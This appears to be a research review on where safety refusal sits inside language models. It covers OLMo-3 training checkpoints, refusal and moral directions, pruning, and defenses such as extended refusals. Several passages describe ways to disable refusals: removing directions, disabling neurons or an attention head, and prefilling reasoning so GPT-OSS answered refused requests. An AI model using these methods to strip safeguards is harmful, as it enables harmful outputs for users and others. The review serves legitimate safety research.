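The Allen Institute for AI released checkpoints from each training stage of OLMo-3, its family of open models. Comparing these checkpoints can show which part of post-training matters, which isn't possible with only a base model and its finished chat version. Pretraining comes first, then midtraining on 100 billion higher-quality tokens, then training on long documents. Post-training consists of supervised fine-tuning on example replies, followed by direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning.

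The table gives the share of harmfulness removed from the seven-billion-parameter model, again for an accuracy loss of at most 0.05 unless stated otherwise.

| Checkpoint after | Prefilling only | Refusals or warnings, before and after | Refusal disabled | Refusal disabled, loss up to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 37.1% | 33%, 8% | not tested | not tested |
| Midtraining | 46.4% | 45%, 13% | not tested | not tested |
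| Long documents | 70.4% | 50%, 58% | not tested | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 46%, 96% | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Preference optimization | 98.0% | 79%, 99% | 83.1% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 87%, 99% | 72.8% | 95.6% |

With prefilling only, separability seems to rise at each stage, partly because these percentages are measured from different starting points. Pruning lowered harmfulness by 0.26 in the pretrained checkpoint, which began at 0.70, and by 0.27 after preference optimization, where it began at 0.28. The tests with refusal disabled are easier to compare because all three checkpoints then began between 0.60 and 0.64.

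In those tests, the main change came between supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. After supervised fine-tuning, pruning mostly made the model refuse. With refusal disabled, more than half of pruning's apparent effect disappeared, and doubling the accuracy budget recovered none of it. From preference optimization onward, pruning damaged harmful generation even with refusal disabled. Orgad and colleagues propose that training first installs a refusal gate, and that further training then gathers the weights critical for harmful answers into a small set.

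This second step depends on the limit set on lost accuracy. An earlier version of the paper set this limit as a percentage of each model's own accuracy. With a loss of up to 10%, or about 0.04 in absolute terms, pruning removed 29.2% of harmfulness after supervised fine-tuning, 36.6% after preference optimization and 29.3% after reinforcement learning. With a loss of up to 20%, the figures were 40.2%, 94.0% and 95.6%. The two versions may not measure accuracy in the same way, but in both, the later checkpoints become separable only once they lose roughly a tenth of their factual accuracy. Harmful generation is still easier to isolate in OLMo-3 after preference optimization than before.

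The rise before post-training is harder to interpret. Between midtraining and the end of the long-document stage, the share removed rose from 46.4% to 70.4%, and pruning began to increase refusals instead of reducing them. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' technical report, they added 1.1 billion tokens from Tülu 3 and 5 billion from Flan, both instruction-tuning datasets, to the midtraining mixture to prepare the model for post-training. If some of those examples were refusals, the model was trained on refusals before post-training began.

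However, midtraining brought only a small gain, and pruning still removed most of the midtrained model's warnings. If the instruction examples explain the later jump, their effect took more training to appear. Something else about the long-document stage could equally explain the jump.

It is also unclear whether preference optimization causes the later change, because each checkpoint has had more training than the one before it, on different data and toward a different objective. Orgad and colleagues say that a more controlled experiment is needed to establish whether preference optimization or something else drives the separation. Such an experiment could continue supervised fine-tuning for as long as preference optimization lasted, using the same requests and the preferred replies. If harmful generation then became just as separable, the additional safety training would matter more than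 the training method.

### Base models that already sound cautious

After ordinary pretraining, harmful generation was entangled with ability in Llama, Mistral and OLMo-3, but much less so in Qwen. Within the 0.05 budget, pruning removed 93.5% of harmfulness from Qwen's 14-billion-parameter base model and 93.4% from its 32-billion-parameter one, about as much as from their chat versions. Both base models often refused or gave warnings before pruning, and did so far more often afterwards. Orgad and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining data contained examples relevant to alignment.

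If they are right, the timing of refusal data may matter less than its presence. Examples that teach refusal would begin to separate harmful generation from the model's other abilities, whether those examples appear in pretraining or post-training. That would support the view that concentration depends on what a model learns, and weaken the idea that pretraining spreads safety through the weights simply because it comes first.

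The refusal rates alone don't support this explanation very well. The midtrained OLMo-3 checkpoint refused or gave warnings 45% of the time, close to the 48% for the Qwen 14B base model, yet pruning removed only half as large a share of its harmfulness. After pruning, that rate fell to 13% in OLMo-3 and rose to 79% in Qwen. Across all models and budgets, Orgad and colleagues found a correlation of 0.656 between the increase in refusal and the reduction in harmfulness. Some of that correlation is expected because a model that refuses more often gives fewer harmful answers.

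The keyword search is also a loose measure of refusal. OLMo-3 after reinforcement learning refused or gave warnings in 87% of its replies to prefilled requests, but its average harmfulness was still 0.45, so many of those replies must have contained both a warning and harmful content. The Qwen 14B base model sounded more cautious than Llama's base model, but its harmfulness score of 0.59 was only slightly lower.

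Qwen's separability may therefore be like OLMo-3's after supervised fine-tuning, when pruning mainly strengthened refusal. Disabling refusal in the Qwen base models before pruning would test this, but Orgad and colleagues ran that test only on chat models. So far, the Qwen result is evidence that pretraining can produce the refusal gate, but not that it can reorganize harmful generation behind it.

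The base models also differ in size. The three that resisted separation have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the two Qwen models have 14 and 32 billion. Among Qwen's chat versions, Orgad and colleagues could not separate harmful generation from ability at 1.5 billion parameters, could do so only with a significant loss of ability at 7 billion, and separated them best at 14 and 32 billion. A Qwen base model with 7 billion parameters would be a fairer comparison for Llama and OLMo-3.

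None of these models was deliberately aligned in pretraining. Qwen's corpus may have contained refusals, but nobody outside the company knows how many, and no matched control without them exists. SafeLM has a documented corpus and a control, but at 1.7 billion parameters it is close in size to the Qwen chat model in which separation failed. If pruning failed to isolate harmful generation in SafeLM, the cause could be the model's size rather than its safety pretraining.

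## How moral understanding and refusal form across OLMo-3's training

Pruning OLMo-3's checkpoints shows when harmful answers become separable from general ability, but not when the model begins to represent morality or refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tracks directions in the 7-billion-parameter model's activations from early pretraining to the end of post-training. The directions that separate moral from neutral text formed early and largely survived post-training. The final refusal direction had little in common with its nearest counterpart in the base model.

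The paper is a preprint by a single author, who published the analysis plans in advance and released the data. Its results concern what ordinary pretraining provides, because OLMo-3 was not aligned during pretraining. They seem to contradict earlier work, which found that base models already had the refusal direction of their chat versions.

### Extracting the directions

Like Arditi and colleagues, Reblitz-Richardson computed each direction as a difference between two average activations. The moral directions came from comparing morally loaded text with neutral text in three datasets (Moral Stories, Understanding Fables and ETHICS). In one illustrative pair, a driver either stops to help a fallen cyclist or slows down behind a cyclist and waits for the light. Reblitz-Richardson averaged activations over the tokens of each text at layer 16 of 32, which gave one direction per dataset. The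 three directions span the rank-3 moral subspace.

That rank is partly a result of the method, because three datasets can't produce more than three directions. The alternative of keeping enough directions to explain 90% of the variation in the differences between paired texts took 385 directions. Even random directions lay mostly inside that subspace, so it couldn't be used to distinguish moral content from anything else.

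To find the refusal direction, Reblitz-Richardson compared activations on 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests at a single position, the control token where the chat format switches to the assistant's turn, which the paper calls the decision token. The same comparison in the base model gave a possible precursor of the refusal direction. But a base model answers many harmful requests, so the precursor may mostly reflect whether a request is harmful, and only slightly whether the model is about to refuse it.

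### What post-training keeps

The table shows how similar these directions are at different points in training.

| Comparison | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Moral subspace at step 1,000 and at the end of pretraining | 0.869 |
| Moral subspace late in pretraining and at its end | 0.999 |
| Moral subspace before and after supervised fine-tuning | 0.757 |
| Moral subspace before post-training and after reinforcement learning | 0.757 to 0.759 |
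| Forerunner early in the last stage of pretraining and at its end | 0.93 |
| Forerunner and the chat model's refusal direction | 0.155 |

After 1,000 training steps, the moral subspace was already close to its final form. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated it by about 40 degrees, and preference optimization and reinforcement learning did not move it further. "Moral understanding" may be too strong a term for something that appears when the model can barely write. A probe separated moral from neutral text with 100% accuracy at every checkpoint, which suggests that the task was too easy to show any development.

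The fair comparison between the base model and the chat model is 0.757 for the moral subspace and 0.155 for refusal, which is a large difference. The paper instead contrasts refusal's 0.155 with a figure of 0.999 for the moral subspace, but the 0.999 compares two points within pretraining. The forerunner of refusal also settled into a stable form during pretraining.

Some of that difference may come from where Reblitz-Richardson measured the activations. The moral directions come from the words of a text, which the model processes in both pretraining and post-training. The refusal direction comes from a control token that has a special role only in the chat format, so post-training might change any direction there more than at ordinary words. Extracting a moral direction at that token in both models would show how much the position matters.

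### What counts as a low similarity

The cosine similarity of 0.155 is high compared with the average of about 0.012, ignoring sign, between two random directions in OLMo-3's 4,096-dimensional residual stream. But activations vary much more along some directions than others, so two unrelated contrasts may both pick up the directions of greatest variation.

A matched null corrects for this by drawing random directions with the same covariance as the activations, so they also lie mostly along the high-variance directions. Suppose a space has 1,000 dimensions, ten with a variance of 100 and the rest with a variance of 1. Two random directions drawn this way typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.15, compared with 0.03 if all dimensions varied equally. In OLMo-3, 95% of the values from the matched null fell below 0.070, so 0.155 is about twice the 95th percentile expected by chance. Reblitz-Richardson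 concludes that the base model has a weak forerunner of the refusal direction.

Even this conclusion depends on the choice of null. At the chat model's decision token, the activations vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, and the paper's null for comparing refusal with moral judgment is 0.41. Against that null, a cosine similarity of 0.155 would not be evidence of any relation. The two directions are about 81 degrees apart whichever null is used.

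Noise doesn't explain the low similarity. Reblitz-Richardson repeatedly split the prompts in half, computed each direction separately from each half, and found a reliability of 0.99 for both the forerunner and the final direction. The forerunner also didn't move toward the final direction during the last stage of pretraining, where their similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 checkpoints. If this is the long-document stage, the training that made harmful answers much easier to prune did not bring the forerunner closer to the final refusal direction.

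Activations also vary less along the final refusal direction than along the forerunner. Compared with random directions from the matched null, the final direction ranked at percentile 0 for this variation and the forerunner at percentile 37.4. Reblitz-Richardson takes this to mean that post-training placed refusal in a direction that carries little other information, which could explain why removing that direction does so little damage.

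Percentile 0 shows that the refusal direction is not aligned with the main directions of variation, but it does not show that its variance is unusually low, because the matched null favors high-variance directions. In the example with 1,000 dimensions, directions from the null have a variance of about 48, while a direction chosen without regard to the activations has a variance of about 2 and would also rank at the very bottom.

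### What refusal depends on

A direction can exist in a model's activations without affecting whether the model refuses. To find out which information does affect refusal, Reblitz-Richardson used interchange patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. The experiment used pairs of similarly worded requests, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help keeping honest records of the employer's funds.

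If a is an activation from one request and b is the matching activation from the other, a full patch replaces a with b. A restricted patch replaces it with

a + P(b − a)

where P projects onto a chosen subspace. Only the part of the difference that lies in the subspace carries over. The transfer coefficient is then

R = effect of the restricted patch / effect of the full patch

Reblitz-Richardson measured these effects at the decision token, using the activation's projections onto the refusal direction and a moral-judgment direction. The moral-judgment direction was computed from activations just before the model approves or disapproves of something. In the first 23 pairs, a full patch changed the refusal projection by 0.083 and patching only the moral subspace changed it by 0.028, so R was about 0.34. Patching a random three-dimensional subspace changed it by only 0.0005.

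The main experiment added 19 more pairs, for a total of 42, and used a ranked set of up to 16 moral directions.

| Moral directions included in the patch | R for refusal | R for moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Patching more moral directions had more influence on moral judgment, but directions after the third made no difference to refusal. Patching a single direction for harmfulness gave an R of 0.33 for refusal, about as much as patching any number of moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo-3's refusal depends on a perception of harm and not on the broader moral content that the model uses in its judgments.

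The experiment gives stronger evidence that refusal does not depend mainly on the 16 moral directions than that it depends on the harmfulness direction. About three quarters of the effect on refusal came from outside the moral directions, but the harmfulness direction accounted for only a third of the full effect, so most of what moves the refusal projection remains unidentified.

The sample is also too small to establish the contrast with moral judgment. When tested directly, the difference between the two kinds of transfer was 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39. By the paper's estimate, resolving it would take about 140 pairs. The extra 19 pairs showed a similar pattern for refusal but were inconclusive on their own, and they added no new measurements of judgment.

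A larger problem is that the experiment measures movement along the refusal direction rather than refusals. When Reblitz-Richardson projected this direction out of the activations at layer 16, the model's refusal rate on 100 harmful requests rose from 62% to 78%. The model newly refused 33 requests and newly answered 17, while removing random directions changed none of its decisions. The direction clearly affects whether the model refuses, but a smaller projection does not necessarily mean fewer refusals.

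Editing the weights instead, so that one layer could no longer write along the refusal direction, lowered refusals from 57.5% to zero. The paper treats the two methods as different interventions and bases its claims about removal on the weight edit. The discrepancy also matters for the SafeLM results, because it shows that one way of removing a direction can fail in a model where another succeeds.

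A measurement reported with the patching results shows that many parts of the network produce the refusal signal. The leading attention head accounted for 11.7% of the attention heads' specific contribution, the top ten for 45%, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. MLP modules supplied 38% of the total signal. Refusal in a post-trained model can therefore depend on one direction in the activations even though dozens of components write to it.

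### Exceptions in other models

In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the patch restricted to moral directions at layer 12 had an R of 0.85 for refusal and 0.79 for moral judgment, while the harmfulness direction alone had an R of 0.59 for refusal. Llama's refusals therefore seem to draw on much of the same moral content as its judgments. At layer 12 in OLMo-3, the moral-direction patch had an R of 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgment. This gap is much smaller than the one at layer 16, so the difference between refusal and judgment in OLMo-3 depends partly on the layer.

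Refusal was also harder to remove from Llama without side effects. Reblitz-Richardson's weight edit lowered Llama's refusal rate from 90% to only 47.5%, and the model's accuracy on 48 questions of moral judgment fell from 75% to 60.4%. Random edits of the same size left accuracy at about 75%. In OLMo-3, moral judgment stayed intact. This is some evidence that refusal is harder to separate from moral judgment when it draws on a broader representation. But the edit changed only one layer, and Arditi and colleagues removed refusal from Llama-3 models more thoroughly by intervening at every layer.

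Qwen 2.5 7B falls in between. Its R for refusal was 0.54 with 16 moral directions and 0.38 with the harmfulness direction alone, so refusal seems to depend on more than harmfulness. The 19 pairs were too few to determine whether refusal depends on moral content as much as judgment does.

For GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the evidence is only correlational. In its written reasoning, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.49 with the harmfulness direction and 0.13 with the rest of the moral subspace. At the end of the user's request, the refusal and harmfulness directions had a similarity of 0.977, but Reblitz-Richardson built them from overlapping examples there, so they were bound to be similar.

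GPT-OSS also provides a rare case of post-trained refusal that removing a single direction could not disable. Removing a direction taken from the end of the prompt ended 4% of refusals on new requests, and removing one taken from the last token of the reasoning ended none. Removing a direction averaged over the reasoning ended 88%, but only by making the output incoherent. Refusal that resists direction removal may still be easy to defeat in another way. When Reblitz-Richardson started the model's reasoning with an argument for treating the request as harmless, the model answered six of ten requests that it had always refused.

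### Did the refusal direction exist before post-training?

According to the paper, post-training builds the refusal direction almost from scratch. Arditi and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in an appendix to their study of refusal directions. They measured how strongly the activations of four base models extended along the refusal directions of the corresponding chat models, and found that the base models already expressed these directions in response to harmful requests.

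The forum post *base llms refuse too* found that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, removing the chat model's refusal direction from the base model stopped most of its refusals, and adding the direction produced more. This suggests that post-training strengthens a mechanism the base model already has.

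*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* tested the reverse transfer, from base to chat. It extracted a refusal direction from each version of Llama 3.1 8B and found very low similarity between the base direction and the post-trained ones. The table shows the results of applying these directions to the finished chat model on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| Direction applied to the chat model | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
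|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| The chat model's own | 1% | 100% |
| From a version with only supervised fine-tuning | 36% | 98% |
| From the base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the chat model. In the version with only supervised fine-tuning, adding the direction made the model refuse 85% of harmless requests, but removing it still did not change how often the model refused harmful ones.

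Much of the disagreement arises because these experiments tested different things. Arditi and colleagues tested whether the chat model's direction separates harmful from harmless requests in the base model. Reblitz-Richardson and *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* tested whether that direction is the one that best summarizes the difference between such requests in the base model. A direction can separate the two kinds of request without being the best summary of how they differ.

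For example, suppose a base model represents harmfulness along one axis and an inclination to refuse along another, perpendicular to it. Compared with harmless requests, harmful ones lie on average 10 units further along the harmfulness axis and 1.6 units further along the refusal axis. Post-training then makes the refusal signal much stronger, and the chat model's refusal direction is exactly the refusal axis. The experiments would give the following results:

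- The chat direction would separate harmful from harmless requests in the base model by 1.6 units, which is easy to detect if activations vary little along it.
- The base model's own difference in means would be (10, 1.6), whose cosine similarity with the refusal axis is 1.6 / √(10² + 1.6²) ≈ 0.16.
- Removing the chat direction from the base model would remove its entire refusal signal.
- Removing the base direction from the chat model would remove only about 0.16² ≈ 2.5% of the refusal signal, so the model would go on refusing.

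In this example, post-training strengthens an existing refusal axis, yet the cosine similarity is almost exactly what Reblitz-Richardson found in OLMo-3. A low similarity between separately extracted directions is therefore not enough to show that post-training created the refusal direction. The example is also plausible, since the same paper found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.16.

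The example doesn't explain every result. In it, removing the base model's own direction would also end that model's refusals. But *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* reports that doing this to the Llama 3.1 8B base model lowered refusals only from 21% to 17%, a change well within the uncertainty for 100 requests. Refusal in that model may use other directions, or the search may not have found a good one.

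The models also differ in their pretraining data. The forum post reports that removing the refusal direction had little effect on the base version of LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data predates ChatGPT. In a comment on the post, one of its authors calls LLaMA 1 7B a pure base model and says much less is known about the pretraining data of Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5. Those two models may have learned to refuse from other assistants' replies in that data. However, LLaMA 1 7B is also less capable, and its replies are often muddled, which makes its refusals harder to interpret.

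The base version of OLMo-3 may have a small refusal signal that its harmfulness signal hides. One could test this by comparing harmful requests that the model refuses with equally harmful ones that it answers. Harmfulness would largely cancel out, leaving a direction more specific to refusal.

### Stable and still low-rank

Even if refusal in OLMo-3 began in pretraining, it could still be concentrated in a few directions. The moral subspace formed early and survived every stage of post-training, yet three directions were enough to track it. The subspace may have somewhat more than three dimensions, since patching more directions kept increasing the effect on moral judgment, but even 16 would be only 0.4% of the residual stream's dimensions.

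Truthfulness is the clearest example of a stable but narrow representation. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* found that a single direction separating true from false statements was very similar in the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. A classifier built from the base model's direction performed within four percentage points of the chat model's own classifier on all six test sets. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also changed the chat model's answers about as effectively as using the chat model's own direction. So pretraining can produce a durable representation that consists largely of one direction, which makes it easy to target with direction removal.

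The moral representation also did not prevent the weight edit from removing OLMo-3's refusals. After the edit, probes could still separate moral from neutral text perfectly, and the model's accuracy on questions of moral judgment was 79%, compared with 75% before. Ordinary pretraining and post-training had evidently left moral judgment and refusal loosely connected in this model. It remains open whether pretraining data that deliberately pairs the two, as SafeLM's does, would connect them more closely.

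## Whether the stage or the content of training decides the concentration

OLMo-3 learns its moral directions early but has only a few of them, so learning something early doesn't guarantee that a network spreads it out. Refusal may be concentrated in post-trained models because developers add it late, as a small change to a finished network. It may also be concentrated because they mostly teach one stock reply to many different requests. Studying ordinary chat models can't separate these explanations, since their late training also teaches the stock replies. Several researchers have kept the training late but changed what it teaches or which parts of the network can learn it.

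### A small change to a finished network

A base model can already recognize harmful requests and continue a refusal that someone has started for it. Post-training mainly has to connect recognition to refusal, and that connection can be small. Safety data that appears in many kinds of text throughout pretraining might instead shape how the network processes all of those kinds of text.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can usefully change a model by training relatively few numbers. This fine-tuning method leaves a weight matrix W as it is and trains only an addition BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 8, it trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.4%, and the addition can change the matrix's output in at most eight directions. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) cites earlier work in which LoRA fine-tuning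 undid the effects of safety training in Llama-2 70B chat. This doesn't prove that the safety training was a low-rank change, because an attacker can block a mechanism without reversing the training that built it.

Nakamura measured the change more directly by running 200 harmful requests through the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For each request, Nakamura subtracted the base model's activation from the chat model's. The effective rank is the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the squared size of these differences. Both versions received the same chat formatting, because different formatting would have made the rank look two to four times as high. Averaged over the layers, the effective rank was 12 in Llama, 17 in Gemma and 16 in Qwen, out of at least 3,584 dimensions.

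Most of this concentration comes from a shift that all the requests share. When Nakamura subtracted the average difference first, the effective rank rose to between 76 and 80. To illustrate, suppose a common shift makes up 94% of the squared size, and the other 6% is spread evenly over 80 directions. Capturing 95% of the squared size takes 15 directions, the common one and 14 of the others. Once the common shift is subtracted, capturing 95% of what remains takes 76.

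The common shift also appeared on harmless questions, so it isn't specific to safety. It could reflect the general change from continuing a text to answering as an assistant. Subtracting the average shift on harmless questions gives a better estimate of what is specific to harmful requests, and raises the effective rank to about 41 in Llama, 43 in Gemma and 59 in Qwen. These ranks are still only 1% to 2% of the dimensions, but they are several times higher than the first figures.

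Nakamura also removed the leading directions of the change from the middle layers of each chat model. Removing one direction ended nearly all refusals in Gemma. In Qwen it took ten to cut the refusal rate from 96% to 6%, and in Llama removing 20 still left a rate of 10%. These counts include some directions that don't matter, since removing Llama's second direction alone had almost no effect. Even so, the results differ too much to be explained only by when refusal was added, since all three developers added it late.

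A comparison of weights also complicates the argument from timing. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) compared the base and chat versions of Qwen 2.5 7B. Every change above their size threshold was in the attention modules, and none was in the 50 MLP neurons they had identified as important for refusal. Yet the model's preference for opening with a refusal had grown from about 4 to about 16 on their scale. They suggest that post-training sends a stronger safety signal through neurons that pretraining had already built. If so, post-training relies on a narrow part of the network that existed before it began.

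The size threshold makes this finding less certain, because many small changes can add up. If a neuron has 3,584 inputs of size 1 and each of its weights changes by 0.001, its total input changes by almost 3.6 when all the changes push it in the same direction.

### Working against a pretrained habit

Liu and colleagues propose a more specific reason why late training produces concentrated refusal. A base model tends to comply with requests, and post-training has to oppose that tendency, which results in what they call an opposition circuit. Behaviors that pretraining produced, such as replying in the language of the prompt, involve no such conflict. They depend on what Liu and colleagues call routing circuits, which are spread across the attention modules.

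Their method looks for MLP neurons that influence the first token of a reply. They measure the average score the model gives to openings such as "Sorry", minus the average for openings such as "Sure". They then misspell the keywords in a harmful request, which weakens refusal, and give each neuron the score

I = c · Δa

where Δa is the change in the neuron's activation and c is how strongly its output pushes toward a refusal opening. If c is 0.5 and the activation falls from 4 to 1, the neuron accounts for a drop of 1.5 in the preference for refusing. The formula requires only two runs of the model per prompt, though finding out whether the neurons matter still requires disabling them.

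In Qwen3 4B, disabling the 50 highest-scoring neurons, 0.014% of the total, lowered the preference for refusing by 64%. On 200 new harmful requests, the preference fell by 57%. Disabling 50 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

Liu and colleagues applied the same procedure to seven other behaviors. One of these, correcting a user's false claim instead of agreeing with it, also depended on few neurons, and disabling 50 of them reduced the model's preference for correction by 80%. Disabling the top 50 neurons had no effect on the other six behaviors, which included recalling facts, recognizing arithmetic and choosing between English and Chinese.

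This gives the clearest prediction for pretraining-aligned models. If a model never acquires a strong tendency to comply with harmful requests, post-training has less to oppose, and the model's safety should look more like a routing circuit. Liu and colleagues did not test any such model. Their theory also rests on only two opposition circuits. Both concern a choice between two kinds of reply, whereas several of the other behaviors are skills. Their classification of tool use is also unclear, because their main table lists it as a behavior that post-training doesn't oppose, while the text says that it does.

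A behavior that depends on attention isn't necessarily distributed. Liu and colleagues cite a study of Llama-2 in which disabling a single attention head raised the attack success rate from 0.04 to 0.64. A search limited to MLP neurons would miss such a head and could make safety look widely spread. Post-trained refusal also varied a lot between models. Disabling 50 neurons reduced the preference for refusing by 39% in Llama 3.2 3B and not at all in Gemma 2 9B, although post-training had worked against the same tendency in both.

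Some safety survived when Liu and colleagues disabled the 50 neurons in Qwen3 4B. On 520 harmful requests, 57% of the replies changed from a stock refusal to a warning that the activity was illegal or unethical, and only three replies complied. The warnings persisted when they disabled 500 neurons. They attribute the warnings to pretraining, but post-training could also have produced them. Comparing these replies with the base model's would help distinguish the two explanations. In another test, disabling 50 neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals into compliance. This is hard to reconcile with only three of 520 replies complying, unless the smaller test, which examined only the first 60 tokens, counted warnings as compliance.

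### One reply to many requests

The argument from content doesn't depend on when training happens. Suppose one layer of a network computes Wx from an input x, and training example i calls for a change δᵢ in the output. A step of gradient descent then changes the weights in proportion to

ΔW = Σᵢ δᵢxᵢᵀ

If every harmful request requires the same change δ, because the reply always opens with the same apology, this sum equals δ(Σᵢxᵢ)ᵀ, which has rank one however many requests there are. When replies differ between requests, the required changes differ too, so the rank can be higher.

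For example, take two requests with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). If both require the same change, (2, 0), then ΔW has rows (2, 2) and (0, 0), and its stable rank is 1. If they require different changes, (2, 0) and (0, 2), then ΔW has rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), and its stable rank is 2.

The calculation is the same whether the step comes early or late, so a stock refusal would require the same narrow change to the weights in pretraining as in post-training. Real training takes many steps through many layers, and the required changes shift as the model learns. The calculation therefore shows only why uniform replies favor a low-rank change, and doesn't establish that the finished mechanism must have rank one.

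Concepts that models clearly learn in pretraining also occupy few directions. Nakamura computed the effective rank for the difference between English and French text and for the difference between questions and statements. In Llama 3.1 8B, these differences occupied 32 to 35 directions, compared with 12 for safety. In Gemma 2 9B, they occupied 31 to 37, compared with 17.

Safety is thus two to three times as concentrated as these other concepts, but all of them fit within about 1% of the dimensions. Nakamura concludes that concepts a network represents along directions are generally low-rank, so low rank alone is not a sign of safety training. A pretraining-aligned model could therefore have low-rank safety simply because networks store such distinctions that way. Comparing its safety with other concepts in the same model is more informative.

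Language choice, like refusal in OLMo-3, involves many components but can still be controlled by a single direction. In Qwen 2.5 3B, disabling 200 neurons linked to language didn't change which language the model used. Yet when Liu and colleagues added a single direction to the activations of Qwen3 4B, the model answered 99.1% of 580 English prompts in Chinese. Such a direction worked in only three of the 19 models they tested, and no direction switched the arithmetic behavior. Language choice and arithmetic are both learned in pretraining, so the difference between them fits the argument that content matters, since choosing between two languages is closer to a yes-or-no decision than arithmetic is.

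Some word patterns learned in pretraining lie along single directions in the layer that scores possible next tokens. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) found such a direction in Gemma 2 2B for the spelling of old printed books, in which the letter s often resembles an f. The direction was virtually the same in the base and chat versions. This is another case of a narrow pretrained feature lasting through post-training, but it is weak evidence about refusal because it concerns vocabulary rather than behavior.

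### Longer refusals

If uniform replies cause the concentration, more varied replies should reduce it even in post-training. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) tested this by teaching three chat models to refuse at greater length. They had GPT-4o write replies to 4,289 harmful requests. Each reply gave a neutral overview of the topic, then a clear refusal, then an ethical explanation. They fine-tuned the models on these replies and 5,711 ordinary exchanges.

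The next table shows the share of 550 harmful questions that each model refused, before and after direction removal, and its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Model | Refusals | Refused before and after removal | MMLU before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B chat | Original | 100%, 20.7% | 47.5, 46.8 |
| Llama-2 7B chat | Extended | 100%, 92.7% | 46.4, 41.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Original | 93.1%, 15.1% | 65.6, 64.0 |
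| Qwen 2.5 3B | Extended | 100%, 90.9% | 65.0, 64.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Original | 93.8%, 13.6% | 60.9, 59.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Extended | 100%, 96.7% | 59.6, 54.4 |

The fine-tuning lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.3 points. Removing a direction afterwards had little effect on the refusal scores but damaged other abilities in two of the three models. In the smallest model, perplexity on web text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, rose from 26.7 to 49.5. Abu Shairah and colleagues infer that refusal had become more intertwined with general ability. The damage could also come from how they selected the direction. They chose the one whose removal reduced refusals most while at least 70% of the replies stayed coherent. If none of the candidates carried much of the refusal signal, removing the chosen direction could have mainly harmed the model's writing.

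The search may have missed the right direction because, like Arditi and colleagues' search, it computed the candidates from activations on the prompt. If a model opens its reply with a neutral overview, whether it refuses may not be settled until the overview ends. Its refusal could then depend on one direction that is strong in the middle of the reply and weak at the end of the prompt. Computing a direction from the token just before the explicit refusal would test this.

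The scoring also favors the extended refusals. The judge classified replies as safe or unsafe, so a harmless overview could count as a refusal even if the model never declined the request. Removing the direction might have deleted the refusal sentence and left only the harmless overview.

Abu Shairah and colleagues also measured the distance between the average final activations for harmful and harmless prompts. In the 1.5B Qwen model, removing the refusal direction shortened this distance by 38% before fine-tuning on extended refusals and by 13% after. In Llama-2, the reductions were 26% and 18%. The removed direction therefore accounted for less of the difference after fine-tuning, which could be because the signal was spread out or because the method picked a worse direction. In Llama-2, fine-tuning had also brought the averages a third closer together before any removal, which would make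 the direction harder to estimate.

The comparison in the table doesn't isolate the effect of refusal length either, because the extended models received more safety training than the originals. Fine-tuning on the same requests with short refusals would be the natural control.

### Explanations and preferences

Nguyen and colleagues came closer to such a control by starting from three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. They trained one version of each on example replies and another on the same prompts with a chain of reasoning before each reply. They also trained a version by preference optimization, with harmful requests from the same source but a training set of a different size. They found the components that mattered by patching activations between harmful and harmless prompts.

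Training on reasoning made refusal more even across layers in Llama and Qwen. The strength of the refusal direction rose gradually through the layers, while in the other versions it peaked in the middle. But this training did not spread refusal evenly over components. In the Llama version trained on reasoning, a single MLP module had a normalized effect of 0.90. In Gemma, ordinary fine-tuning and preference optimization distributed refusal evenly, with effects between 0.24 and 0.47 for all the components tested, while the reasoning version depended on them more unevenly.

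Neither longer, explained replies nor preference optimization therefore reliably spreads refusal by every measure. The effect of the same training content depends on the training objective and the base model. But these measurements cover only the most influential layers and attention heads, and Nguyen and colleagues did not check whether refusal in each version would persist after pruning or direction removal.

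The more even versions of Gemma refused far more harmless requests that sound dangerous, 36.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after preference optimization, compared with 0.8% for the version trained on reasoning. But the reasoning version scored roughly ten points lower than the ordinarily fine-tuned one on a 200-question sample of MMLU.

### Training with the safety neurons switched off

The strongest evidence that fine-tuning can spread refusal comes from a method that changes where the network can learn it. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) disabled a model's safety neurons during training so that other parts of the network had to take over:

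1. Compare activations on pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts, and select the MLP neurons that differ most.
2. Disable the most important of these neurons and train the rest of the network to prefer safe replies over harmful ones.
3. Disable more of the selected neurons at regular intervals until all of them are off.
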